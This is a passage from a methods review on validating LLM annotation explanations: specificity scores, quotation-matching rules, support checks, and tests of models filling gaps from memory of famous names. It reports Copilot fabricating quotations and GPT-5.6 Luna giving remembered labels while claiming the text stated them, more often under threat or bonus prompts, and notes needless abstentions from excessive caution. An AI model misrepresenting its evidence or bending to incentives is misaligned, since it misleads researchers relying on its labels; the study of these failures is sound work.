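Suppose a piece of feedback has 10 sentences, 6 of which refer to the essay, and those 6 refer to 9 of the essay's 30 sentences. Then p = 6/10 = 0.6 and r = 9/30 = 0.3, so F1 = (2 × 0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. This harmonic mean is closer to the lower proportion than the ordinary average of 0.45 is, so feedback scores high only if both proportions are high. If no sentence refers to the essay, the score is zero, so the measure can identify generic feedback that a check for false claims would miss.

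The paper calls p "faithfulness", although p does not measure faithfulness in the sense used earlier. GPT-4o finds the references by extracting the parts of the essay that the feedback quotes directly. Chu and colleagues use the score to rank three versions of feedback on the same essay, and they train a small model on about 41,000 examples to pick the more specific version. They do not use the score to estimate how common generic feedback is.

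Whether r belongs in the score depends on the label. Feedback that draws on more of an essay can better justify the grade, but one sentence of the text is enough to justify a label such as "personal attack". If a one-sentence explanation quotes the only insult in a 30-sentence post, p is 1 but r is 1/30, so F1 is only about 0.06. For most annotation tasks, p alone would be the better measure.

Neither proportion measures whether the reference supports the label. The comment about Hale has two sentences, and the second contains both "a liar and a coward" and "the new bus timetable is a joke". A one-sentence explanation gets p = 1, r = 1/2 and F1 = 0.67 whether it quotes the insult to Hale or the remark about the timetable.

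A comment can also quote the text and otherwise be generic. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had six models comment on school essays and told them to attach each comment to an exact excerpt. The models' comments on a given assignment were 27% to 50% more alike in meaning than comments by experienced teachers. When the researchers replaced quotations and suggested rewordings with placeholders, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%. This means that more of the models' apparent variety than the teachers' came from the students' own words. Similar comments can still be useful, as when "check the spelling of" is followed by a misspelt word. But a comment can count fully towards p even if everything outside its quotation marks would fit any essay.

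*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) used a single rating instead of the two proportions. Over one semester, 283 Estonian students wrote short reflective essays, pasted them into a chatbot of their choice with a shared prompt and then commented on the feedback. GPT-5.4 rated how closely each of the 2,988 pieces of feedback engaged with its essay, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave 91% a 4 ("mostly specific"), 8% a 5 ("highly specific") and fewer than 1% a 3 or lower.

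After the fourth assignment, the teachers revised the prompt to ask for more concrete feedback grounded in the essay. The share of top scores rose from 2% to 11%, and the share of scores from 1 to 3 fell from 2% to below 1%. After adjustment for differences between students and the assignment's position in the semester, the odds of a top score roughly tripled. Students also complained less often that feedback was generic or repetitive when it was more specific, though specificity alone did not make them find it useful. The new prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because no parallel group used the old prompt and the default version of ChatGPT, the most popular tool, changed during the semester.

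This is the most encouraging result so far, and it comes from current models in ordinary use. But the ratings came from a model judge, and nobody compared its ratings on this scale with human ratings. Karjus and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 against two people on 25 essays and student comments, but only for the students' reactions and the depth of the essays, not for the specificity of the feedback. The scale also separates cases poorly, since 91% of them received the same value. Because the revised prompt explicitly asked for references to the essay, the scores do not show what a model does when a codebook only asks for an explanation of a label.

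### Matching an explanation to its source

Researchers can test whether a reader can tell which text an explanation belongs to, which avoids having to define a reference. Schaus and Ronval (2026) did this in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, using a mathematics entrance examination in Belgium. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the handwritten scripts by deciding whether each one met a list of criteria, and wrote a paragraph of feedback for the student. For one trigonometry question, the same model then received each of the 442 answers again, along with the feedback on that answer and some feedback on other students' answers to the question. It had to rank the pieces of feedback by how well they fitted the answer.

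The model ranked the right feedback first in 95.9% of cases with two candidates, compared with 50% expected by guessing, and in 89.6% of cases with five, compared with 20%. In most of the remaining cases with five candidates, it ranked the right feedback second.

Schaus and Ronval conclude that the feedback is specific to each answer and not a restatement of the criteria. The result supports only part of that, because they drew the distractors at random. Most distractors will have come from students who met different criteria, so feedback that merely listed which criteria a student had met would often be enough to find the right script. Let q be the chance that a distractor comes from a student who met exactly the same criteria, and suppose that the judge grades the script correctly and guesses when several candidates fit. Wholly generic feedback would then be matched correctly at a rate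 of:

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / (nq)

With q = 0.05, this gives 97.5% for two candidates and 90.5% for five, close to the rates in the study. With q = 0.1, it gives 95% and 82%. The value of q is unknown, but a low value is plausible because the paper's worked example has five yes-or-no criteria, which allow 32 combinations.

With random distractors, feedback can also score better by revealing the label, information that the earlier formal measure of specificity leaves out. Drawing distractors from scripts that met the same criteria would fix this. Generic feedback would then do no better than chance, and any success above 1/n would have to come from details of the student's work.

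Another problem with using one model as both writer and judge is that the judge may repeat the writer's mistakes. If the model misreads a minus sign when it grades a script and again when it judges, it will match the script to feedback about an error the student never made. Human judges, or at least a different model, would make this less likely. Schaus and Ronval rightly point out that the judge cannot simply favour its own style, because the same model wrote all the candidates.

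*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) describes an older test, citation masking and recovery, which works on single sentences. A model receives a claim, a verdict such as "false" and several numbered passages of evidence, and writes an explanation that cites the passages by number. The researchers pick one passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it. Annotators then read the passage and the explanation, and mark every sentence that should cite the passage. If the original citations were accurate and specific, the annotators should be able to restore the deleted ones.

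The score is again an F1, comparing the sentences that annotators marked with those that originally cited the passage. Suppose two sentences cited the passage and an annotator marks three, including those two. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. On 100 political claims, explanations by the 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest average score with human annotators, 0.74. Those by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored around 0.5.

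Xing and colleagues also used models as annotators so that they could test every passage, not just one per claim. With GPT-4 as the annotator and a pass mark of 0.6, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations were fully attributed even when people had selected the evidence, and only 9% were when GPT-4 had selected its own. These models are now far out of date, but the spread between annotators is still a reason for caution. For the same explanations with human-selected evidence, the share rated fully attributed ranged from 19% to 66% depending on which model did the annotating.

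Good citations can still get a low score if two passages say nearly the same thing or the annotator overlooks a sentence. A high score shows that a sentence and a passage belong together, but not that the passage justifies the verdict. Researchers could adapt the method to annotation by numbering the sentences of a text and asking the model to cite them in its explanation. Even then, the test would cover only the sentences of the explanation that cite something. If a generic sentence has no citation and resembles none of the passages, no annotator will mark it and the score will not change.

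## Checking quotations against the source

Models change capitals, drop words and join separate sentences when they quote, so whoever writes the check has to decide how much a quotation may differ from the source and still pass. Published studies set different limits, which is one reason their failure rates range from almost nothing to more than half.

### From exact to fuzzy matching

Three studies describe their matching rules in detail. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had fourteen models answer clinical questions from treatment guidelines and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had models write and answer questions about Canadian federal statutes, quoting the statute as evidence. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a new research paper with earlier ones and reports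 whether any of them undercuts its claims of novelty.

Together, their rules form a sequence from strict to loose:

1. Exact match: the quotation occurs in the source character for character.
2. Normalised match: the program first removes differences of presentation from both texts. In the clinical study it ignores capitals, treats all dashes and quotation marks alike, reduces runs of spaces to one, and strips bullets, table markup and the guideline's own reference numbers.
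3. Match with an ellipsis: the program splits the quotation at the ellipsis and searches for each fragment. The clinical study requires the fragments to occur in their original order, ignores any shorter than ten characters, and fails the quotation unless at least two remain.
4. Joined fragments: the quotation combines passages from separate places, and every piece occurs word for word in the source.
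5. Fuzzy match: enough of the words line up with a passage in the source, even if some differ.

Xu and colleagues added the rule for joined fragments after reading the output of their answering model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The prompt required character-for-character quotation without ellipses, but the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, skipping those in between. Lawyers quote statutes this way too, but a simple search would count the result as fabricated. The quotation fails if the program finds only some of the fragments.

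The choice of rule matters much more for some models than for others. In the clinical study, 99.5% of the quotations from Claude Opus 5 matched exactly, and the looser rules raised this to 100%. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the looser rules raised the share of matching quotations from 44.8% to 69.0%.

Looser rules could also let fabricated quotations through. An experiment that Xu and colleagues designed for another purpose gives some idea of the risk. They gave 195 test questions to two small models, Qwen3-4B and a version of it they had trained on their own data. Each model answered once with the statute in the prompt and once without it.

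| Model | Statute in the prompt? | Quotations | Exact, or different only in spacing | Accepted under all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | Yes | 344 | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | No | 273 | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | Yes | 57 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | No | 184 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The looser rules accepted another 11 or 12 quotations in every hundred when the statute was in the prompt, and at most one more when it was not. So, at least for these two models, the looser rules accepted few additional quotations that a model wrote without seeing the source. The Xu study did not use fuzzy matching, though, which is the riskiest rule.

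OpenNovelty's fuzzy rule works on "anchors", which are stretches of the quotation at least 20 characters long. An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of its words line up with the source. The program then combines two numbers, the share of anchors that are hits (h) and the average coverage of those hits (c):

confidence = 0.7c + 0.3h

If more than 300 words or punctuation marks separate one hit from the next in the source, the program halves the result. A quotation passes if its confidence is above 0.6.

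The formula can pass a quotation that is mostly invented and fail one whose words are all real. Misses hardly lower the confidence, because c is an average over the hits alone. Suppose the model copied one of a quotation's five anchors perfectly and invented the other four. Then c = 1 and h = 0.2, so the confidence is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and the quotation passes. If every word is real but the hits are far apart, the confidence is at most 0.5, so the quotation always fails. The rule for joined fragments would fail the first quotation and pass the second.

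### Three quotations about Councillor Hale

The comment from the local news site reads: "Library shut on Mondays again. Councillor Hale is a liar and a coward, and the new bus timetable is a joke." Suppose a model labels it a "personal attack" and gives one of the three quotations below as its reason. Each quotation counts as a single anchor in the fuzzy scores.

| Quotation | Exact or normalised | With an ellipsis | Joined fragments | Fuzzy | Would the quoted words support the label? |
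|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Councillor Hale is a thief and a coward" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes (0.91) | Yes |
| "Councillor Hale is … a joke" | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes (0.86) | Yes |
| "Library shut on Mondays again" | Passes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |

Seven of the first quotation's eight words match the comment, so coverage is 7/8 = 0.875 and confidence is 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 = 0.91. But the eighth word changes the writer's accusation of lying into one of theft.

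Both halves of the second quotation appear in the source, but "a joke" describes the timetable there. The ellipsis rule rejects the quotation only by luck. The program ignores "a joke" because it has only six characters, which leaves one fragment. A rule for joined fragments accepts the quotation unless the rule also sets a minimum length. The fuzzy rule accepts it because four of its five words match "Councillor Hale is a liar".

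Only a test of support can reject the third quotation, as with the earlier one about the bus timetable.

Checking that a quotation supports the label cannot make up for a loose match, though. A judge who sees only the label and the quotation will accept the first two quotations, because calling a councillor a thief or a joke is an insult. One remedy is for the program to find the passage, replace the model's wording with the source's, and restore whatever an ellipsis left out. The judge would then read "Councillor Hale is a liar and a coward" instead of the version with "thief", and would see that the joke in the second quotation is the timetable.

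### Why true quotations fail

Strict matching has the opposite problem, as a large audit shows. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of traits such as adult size, water temperature and toxicity for about 410,000 species of tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. A model read a short Chinese description of each species, filled in the traits and copied the words that justified each value. Of the 5,427,588 stored values with a quotation, 4,891,357 (90.12%) had a quotation that appeared exactly in the description.

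Wang gives two reasons why genuine quotations failed:

- The search did not cover all the text that the model had used. About 246,000 quotations came from a separate summary card. The worst affected trait was a species' listing under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, for which only 20.2% of quotations matched. Without this trait, the overall rate rises to 93.49%.
- The search ran on a version of the description in which every straight double quotation mark had a backslash in front of it. A quotation that contained such a mark could not match.

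These reasons may not explain all the failures. Even if every quotation from a summary card failed, about 290,000 of the 536,231 failures would still need another explanation. Wang does not say how many of those the backslashes caused.

The 90% also doesn't measure how reliably the model quotes, because a filter had already discarded the 1,025,226 proposed values (about 15%) whose quotations did not match. Every stored value had passed this filter, which Wang also describes as an exact search of the description. More than half a million quotations therefore passed one exact search and failed a later one. Anyone who reports a match rate should state which text the program searched and in what form, and should check a sample of the failures before calling them fabricated.

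References to laws and court cases cause a different difficulty, because people write the same reference in many ways. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had DeepSeek V3 break down 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into legal questions and list the references relevant to each. A program then searched the judgment for each reference's wording, with spaces and punctuation removed. If that failed, it used a parser to convert the references in the model's output and the judgment into standard identifiers and compared those. If that also failed, it looked for the reference's number within 100 characters of its year. References that failed all three searches were dropped from the output.

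The last search is the weakest. An invented "judgment 120 of 2021" could in principle pass it because the text mentions 120 euros shortly before the year 2021.

The model also wrote "citation reasons", short statements of why the judge cited a law or case. These are the part of the output closest to an explanation of a label, and the filter does not check them. Piccioli and colleagues point out that an automatic check of free text would need a second model, which could also make things up. For their evaluation, which included scores for the free-text fields, they had two experts with doctorates in tax law annotate 50 judgments.

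### The dispute over interview quotations

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) took five public datasets on health topics that researchers had already analysed in print. In September 2024 they asked Microsoft Copilot for a thematic analysis of each, which describes recurring themes and supports them with quotations. They then searched the data for every quotation, whole and in parts. On average, 36.0% of Copilot's quotations were correct, 6.5% were modified and 57.5% were fabricated.

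These figures come from the original article of September 2025. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) published a *Correction* to it on 25 November, and anyone who reuses the figures should check them against the correction. One passage in the original also mistakenly gives the rates of fabricated and modified quotations as 44.5% and 9.3%, which are standard deviations according to the article's table.

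The sample is small. The averages per dataset imply 58 quotations in total, of which 22 were correct, 3 modified and 33 fabricated. Results varied widely between datasets, with all 14 quotations correct in one and 33 of 44 (75%) fabricated across the other four. With five datasets and a standard deviation of 44.5 points, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 2% to more than 100%. The study shows that Copilot could fail badly at this task, but its results can't be used to estimate a general rate.

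The definition of "fabricated" also matters. Jowsey and colleagues called quotations fabricated when they could not find them in the data in whole or in part. One of their examples begins "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland". This reads like a summary in quotation marks, and they suspect that Copilot merged several statements. The quotation is still fabricated, because nobody said or wrote those words, but the idea may well be in the data.

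Their category of "modified" quotations, on the other hand, is generous. It is meant for quotations in which some words differ but the message is the same. In one example, from a published article by human researchers, a health worker mentions "cleaning used masks", which does not appear in the transcript. Under a strict rule, all the modified quotations would fail, including this one, and Copilot's average failure rate would be 64%.

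On average, 79.1% of the quotations in the published articles were correct and 14.8% counted as fabricated. But one of the five research teams had published only 15 of its 54 interviews, so quotations from the other 39 could not match. The search did not cover the whole source, as with the summary cards in the species database.

Copilot's instructions probably contributed to the result. In response to a single prompt, it had to code the data, develop four to eight themes, count the participants behind each theme, supply quotations and document the process, all within 800 words. Copilot took one to two minutes. Most of its quotations came from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long.

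One possible explanation is that Copilot had only part of each document in its input when it wrote its answer. Jowsey and colleagues did not test this, but in the experiment with Canadian statutes, the share of quotations that matched nothing rose from 19.5% to 83.2% when Xu and colleagues withheld the statute from their trained model.

In December 2025 De Paoli repeated part of the work with a stepwise method and found that the quotations he sampled were in the data. Both results can be right, because a stepwise method can have the model copy passages as it reads them and work out the themes later, while a single prompt has it produce quotations for themes it has already chosen. De Paoli's result suggests that fabrication isn't inevitable in this kind of work, but it does not show that Copilot's original quotations were accurate.

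Even if every quotation in a random sample of n matches the source, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That is 10% for 30 quotations and 1% for 300. A direct test would give the same model the same data under both methods and have a program check every quotation.

Copilot's result is also more than two years old. In the clinical study, which put the relevant guideline sections into the prompt, eleven of the fourteen models had match rates above 94%, and two reached 100%. The other three were small models. A high rate of fabricated quotations would be surprising from a capable current model with the source in its prompt, and the first thing to check is whether the prompt included the whole text.

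### What to do when a quotation fails

For each claim in a new paper, OpenNovelty decides whether an earlier paper can refute the claim's novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. A verdict of "can refute" requires quotations from both papers. If no quotation matches the source text, the program changes the verdict to "cannot refute". The developers accept that this will miss some genuine overlaps, because they think a false accusation does more harm to a paper's authors than a missed overlap. They have run the system on more than 500 conference submissions but have not yet compared its verdicts with expert assessments, which they plan to do.

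Rejecting a label when its quotation fails is a reasonable policy for accusations, but it can distort the results of annotation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are personal attacks and the model labels all of them correctly, but 10% of its quotations fail. Changing those labels to "not an attack" lowers the count to 180. The policy can only lower the count, because "not an attack" needs no quotation, since no passage could prove it.

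Failed quotations do more harm if they are more common for some writers than for others, as might happen if a model corrects spelling or dialect when it copies. Suppose two groups both have a true rate of 20%, but 5% of quotations fail in one group and 25% in the other. Their rates will then appear to be 19% and 15%. Ashwin and colleagues found this kind of bias in the interviews from Bangladesh, but here checking the quotations would cause it.

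The other studies remove material without reversing a verdict. Xu and colleagues delete the whole question if any of its quotations fails the check. This does little harm when building a training set, but in a survey it creates missing data. Wang's filter drops the value. The Italian pipeline drops the legal reference and keeps the rest of the output, including a summary of the judge's reasoning that may still depend on the dropped reference.

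A failed quotation is strong evidence against the explanation but much weaker evidence against the label, because a model can label the comment about Hale correctly and still misquote it. For annotation, it seems best to keep the label provisionally, mark it as unverified and send it to a person, or at least to report the number of such labels in each group being compared. Asking the model for another quotation takes less work, but after repeated attempts a model that cannot find a relevant passage may pass the check with a real but irrelevant one, such as the sentence about the library.

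### Quotations that match but do not support the claim

The clinical study also measured how often matching quotations supported the claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 222 questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the matching quotations supported all, some or none of the claim's points.

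| Model | Quotations that matched | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported | Fully supported after a change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
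| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source, but Gemini's quotations fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. Across all fourteen models, 66.2% to 100% of quotations matched, and 33.8% to 79.0% of claims with a matching quotation were fully supported. Match rate alone would therefore be a poor way to choose between these models.

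Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation did not cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. Quotations that supported no part of the claim were rare, except among the weakest models.

An explanation of a label can fail in the same way. Suppose a model writes that the comment insults Hale over the library's opening hours, and quotes "a liar and a coward". The quotation is exact and supports the label, but the claim about opening hours is the model's own interpretation.

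Long claims were harder to support, and Claude Opus 5 wrote many of them, but length does not explain the whole difference between it and GPT-5.4. Among claims of fewer than 25 words that had a matching quotation, 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

Zhang and colleagues had asked for a "SHORT" passage, which explains part of the shortfall. When they asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", the share of fully supported claims rose for thirteen of the fourteen models, and the quotations became about 27% longer on average. An annotation project could add a similar instruction with almost no extra effort.

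A model can also get a low score when the source supports its claims but its quotations are too short to show it. Zhang and colleagues had the judge search for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that each model had read, and a program checked that the passages the judge returned were real. With these passages added, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of its claims did have a basis in the guidelines.

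The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations and agreed with the main judge on 91% and 89% of them. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, rated 29.6% of the Claude Opus 5 claims that had a matching quotation as fully supported, compared with 37.8% for the main judge. The share of all Claude Opus 5 claims that were fully supported also varied across three rounds, at 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%.

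The judge in the clinical study saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the surrounding guideline. That suited the study's aim of finding out whether a clinician could verify a claim on the spot. But a judge that sees only the quotations cannot detect when one misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, if a comment says "I would never say that Councillor Hale is a liar and a coward", a quotation of the last eight words matches the comment exactly and seems to support the label "personal attack".

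Statutes raise the same problem, because an exception often stands apart from the rule. One example in *GRACE* concerns an embassy that buys a house in Ottawa. A Canadian act prohibits non-Canadians from buying residential property. A quotation of that rule would match the source exactly and appear to show that the purchase was illegal, but a later subsection exempts foreign states that buy property for diplomatic purposes. Xu and colleagues therefore gave their model judge the full act and asked whether the answer accounted for every applicable provision. The judge read only a sample of the answers, so some of the others may still have this fault.

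For annotation, the judge should see the quotation in context, or the whole text if it is short. Even when the quotation supports the label in context, the model may not have relied on it.

Wang checked 100 quotations from the species database and found that all of them supported the stored value. With a sample of this size, the true rate of support could still be as low as about 96%, and nobody else has repeated the check. The source can also be wrong. Another language model wrote the species descriptions, and if one of them wrongly states that a plant is harmless to cats, the database can store that error with an exact quotation that supports it.

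## What models do when the text gives no evidence

If a text contains no supporting passage, an explanation of any answer except "cannot determine" has to draw on something outside the text. Wang and Song tested whether leading commercial models abstain in this situation.

### Famous names in ordinary texts

The sample consisted of 995 public figures. They came from the 1,000 most viewed English Wikipedia pages about people from October 2025 to October 2026, excluding five pages that were not about individuals, such as those about a duo and a dynasty. Each person's occupation, age, country of residence and gender came from Wikidata, a public database. A well-informed model could supply these facts from memory.

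They then wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name as the public figure, in four versions:

- The text contradicts the known facts outright, like the earlier example of the plumber in Winnipeg.
- The text contradicts them through clues. The person was born in 1968, fixes leaking pipes and lives in Winnipeg.
- The text omits them, like the earlier example of the choir.
- The text states facts that match the public figure.

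Each version also appeared under up to four control names, with the rest of the text unchanged. One shared the figure's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name that fitted the same region and gender. If only the exact famous name changes the label, the likely cause is what the model knows about that person.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the texts in late October 2026. Wang and Song told the models to use only what the text states or clearly implies, let them answer "cannot determine" for every label, and asked for a one-sentence explanation. In separate sessions, they also asked the models whether they knew a real person by each name. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the public figures.

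### Texts that contradict what the model knows

When the text contradicted the known facts, no model chose a remembered label. All three got at least 99.9% of occupations right when the text stated them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 93.9% right when the text only gave clues, but its mistakes did not lean towards the famous person's occupation, so it had probably misread the clues.

These texts were an easy test of conflict, because a plumber in Winnipeg and a film star can share a name without contradiction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used statements that contradicted the facts, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Slightly older models from the same three families gave the answer in the sentence 98% to 99% of the time. But when the models had first answered from memory in the same conversation, the rate fell to 85% for Claude Sonnet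 4.6 and 84% for GPT-5.5, and the models followed the sentence less often when the fact was well known. A project that asks a model who somebody is, and then asks for labels in the same conversation, might therefore not get Wang and Song's perfect result.

### Texts that leave the facts out

When the text gave no evidence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country, whatever the name. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied the remembered occupation instead, and did so 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 19.3). The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country.

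Luna never supplied the famous person's details for synthetic names or for names that shared only a first name or surname. Near misses triggered a remembered label about 1% of the time. The effect also disappeared for the 14 figures in the comparison whom Luna had not recognised, though that is a small sample.

To avoid fitting their claims to chance patterns, Wang and Song explored the results for 300 figures, fixed ten predictions for each model, and then tested those predictions once on the other 695 figures. The gap for occupation was 16.3 points in this second group.

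One text reads, "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." Luna labelled the occupation "entertainment" and explained that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer". Sheryl Crow is a famous singer, but the text doesn't identify her as an entertainer. Luna's explanation presents outside information as if the text stated it.

Several of the checks described earlier would miss this. The explanation contains no quotation, so a quotation check would not reject it. It mentions a name that occurs in the text, so a count of references could include it. A model judge that can also identify Sheryl Crow might accept the claim. An explanation such as "The text gives no occupation, but Sheryl Crow is a well-known singer" would have been an equally invalid reason for the label, but a reader could have seen the problem at once.

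### Why the unsupported labels were nearly all true

Luna gave 359 unsupported labels for occupation, age and country under the famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. Checking the labels against Wikidata would therefore miss all but five of the 359 errors that checking them against the texts would find.

The labels were true because they came from accurate memories, probably the ones Luna was most confident in. When Wang and Song asked about the public figures directly, Luna gave the right country for 87.2% of those it recognised, but all 67 of its unsupported country labels were right. If those 67 had been drawn at random from its memories, the chance of all being right would be about 1 in 10,000. The gap for occupation was also 30.7 points for people whose Wikipedia pages had drawn steady attention and 7.3 points for people who had attracted a single month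 of interest.

As a result, the model fills gaps mostly where a fact check would confirm its answer. Names can influence human coders too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer attached different party names to political statements. Coders rated statements attributed to the Greens more positively and those attributed to the FPÖ, a far-right Austrian party, more negatively. The names of centrist parties had no effect.

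### Threats and bonuses

Wang and Song next added one sentence to the prompt. In the speed version, they told the model to work fast and not deliberate. In the threat version, they said that the project would compare its labels with expert labels and remove annotators with low accuracy. In the bonus version, they promised a reward for every specific label but nothing for "cannot determine". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Luna gave remembered labels for famous names than for synthetic ones.

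| Label | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The other two models never exceeded 0.1 points. Almost all of Luna's unsupported labels were again true of the famous person (603 of 617 under the threat and 655 of 672 under the bonus).

The bonus result is less surprising, since the bonus rewards the model for breaking the codebook. The threat matters more in practice, because a researcher might well write such a sentence to encourage careful work. But the sentence leaves unclear what the experts base their labels on. If they follow the text, the accurate answer is "cannot determine", but if accuracy means being right about the person, it is the remembered occupation. Wang and Song think Luna assumed the second meaning. They recommend that prompts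 define accuracy as agreement with the text and do not penalise abstention.

The option to abstain may also matter. In another test, the models read short notes about job applicants, which mentioned only things like hobbies, and rated their suitability for senior leadership from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had never given a remembered label, rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher on average than the others, whose mean was 1.08. The scale had no "cannot determine" option, so the model's knowledge of the names could have affected the scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone a 5, which is effectively abstaining. Luna also rated applicants with famous names higher, by 0.22 points, but that effect did not pass the stricter test on the second group of figures.

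### A reminder and a mask

Two simple changes to the prompt eliminated Luna's remembered labels for occupation, age and country. One was a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure, and that the model should label only what the text contains. The other was name masking, in which a program replaces the name with a placeholder. When the text contained the facts, accuracy on these three labels stayed at 99% or higher under both changes.

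The reminder was true of these texts because Wang and Song had invented the people in them. In a collection of real news, many stories would be about the famous person, and "They are not that figure" would be false. A safer version would keep only the instruction to label what the text contains. Wang and Song did not test that instruction on its own, and Luna did not always follow a similar one in the standard prompt.

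Masking is also harder in real texts. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, masked names in 2,554 real claims and asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to judge them true or false from its own knowledge. The claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine against some person, because the masking software mislabeled COVID-19 as a person's name. The model switched from complete confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was false. Masking had removed much of the claim's meaning as well as the cue to the model's memory.

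The test also shows how overall accuracy can hide a model's use of memory. Masking reduced accuracy only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model recognised as true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. The model correctly labelled about 238 fewer true claims and about 158 more false claims, and these changes largely cancelled out. It was allowed to use its memory in this test, so doing so did not violate a codebook.

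Researchers who do not want to rely on masked texts can still use them for an audit. Wang and Song compared each model's labels with and without the name, and flagged the texts where the two labels differed. This flagged 12.5% of Luna's texts, 6.3% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 1.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of texts that did support a label. The comparison doubles the number of requests to the model, but a project could run it on a sample.

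### Gender inferred from names

Wang and Song analyse gender separately because a name can suggest a person's gender even to someone who has never heard of that person. The name Sheryl suggests the same gender whether it belongs to Sheryl Crow or to someone unknown, so the comparison with control names cannot isolate what the model knows about the famous person.

All three models sometimes inferred gender from the name when the text contained no other clue. Across all names, Luna abstained 67.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 86.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 93.4%. Fame had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained less often for famous names than for synthetic ones (78.1% against 83.1%), Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained more often (97.9% against 90.5%), and Luna showed no reliable difference. The threat reduced Luna's abstention rate to 49.8%, and the bonus reduced it to 51.2%.

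Wang and Song count every inference from a name as invalid. This is stricter than their judgement about the singer's occupation, because the name is part of the text and the prompt allowed anything the text "clearly implies". A codebook for gender should state whether a first name is enough evidence.

Masking the name and adding the reminder had opposite effects on texts that did indicate gender, through pronouns such as "she". With the name masked, all three models labelled gender correctly every time, up from 85.9% for Luna and 92.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reminder lowered Luna's accuracy to 77.7% and raised its abstention rate from 8.0% to 11.2%. If both figures cover the same texts, the extra abstentions account for 3.2 of the 8.2 points lost, and additional wrong labels account for the other 5.0.

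Wang and Song attribute the fall to excessive caution, which other researchers have also seen cause similar problems. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) reports that, on clinical cases with missing information, models and prompts with fewer premature judgements had more needless abstentions. Its conclusion that this trade-off is inevitable seems too strong, because masking removed Luna's memory shortcuts with almost no downside, at least in very simple texts.

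### From artificial texts to real conversations

The 17-point gap can't be used to estimate how often memory shortcuts occur in practice. The texts were a few sentences long and came from templates, and the names belonged to some of the world's most famous people. Each model answered each prompt once, so the confidence intervals do not cover variation between repeated answers. Two of the three models had no shortcuts on these labels. However, Wang and Song counted only exact matches with the Wikidata facts, so near matches would add to the count.

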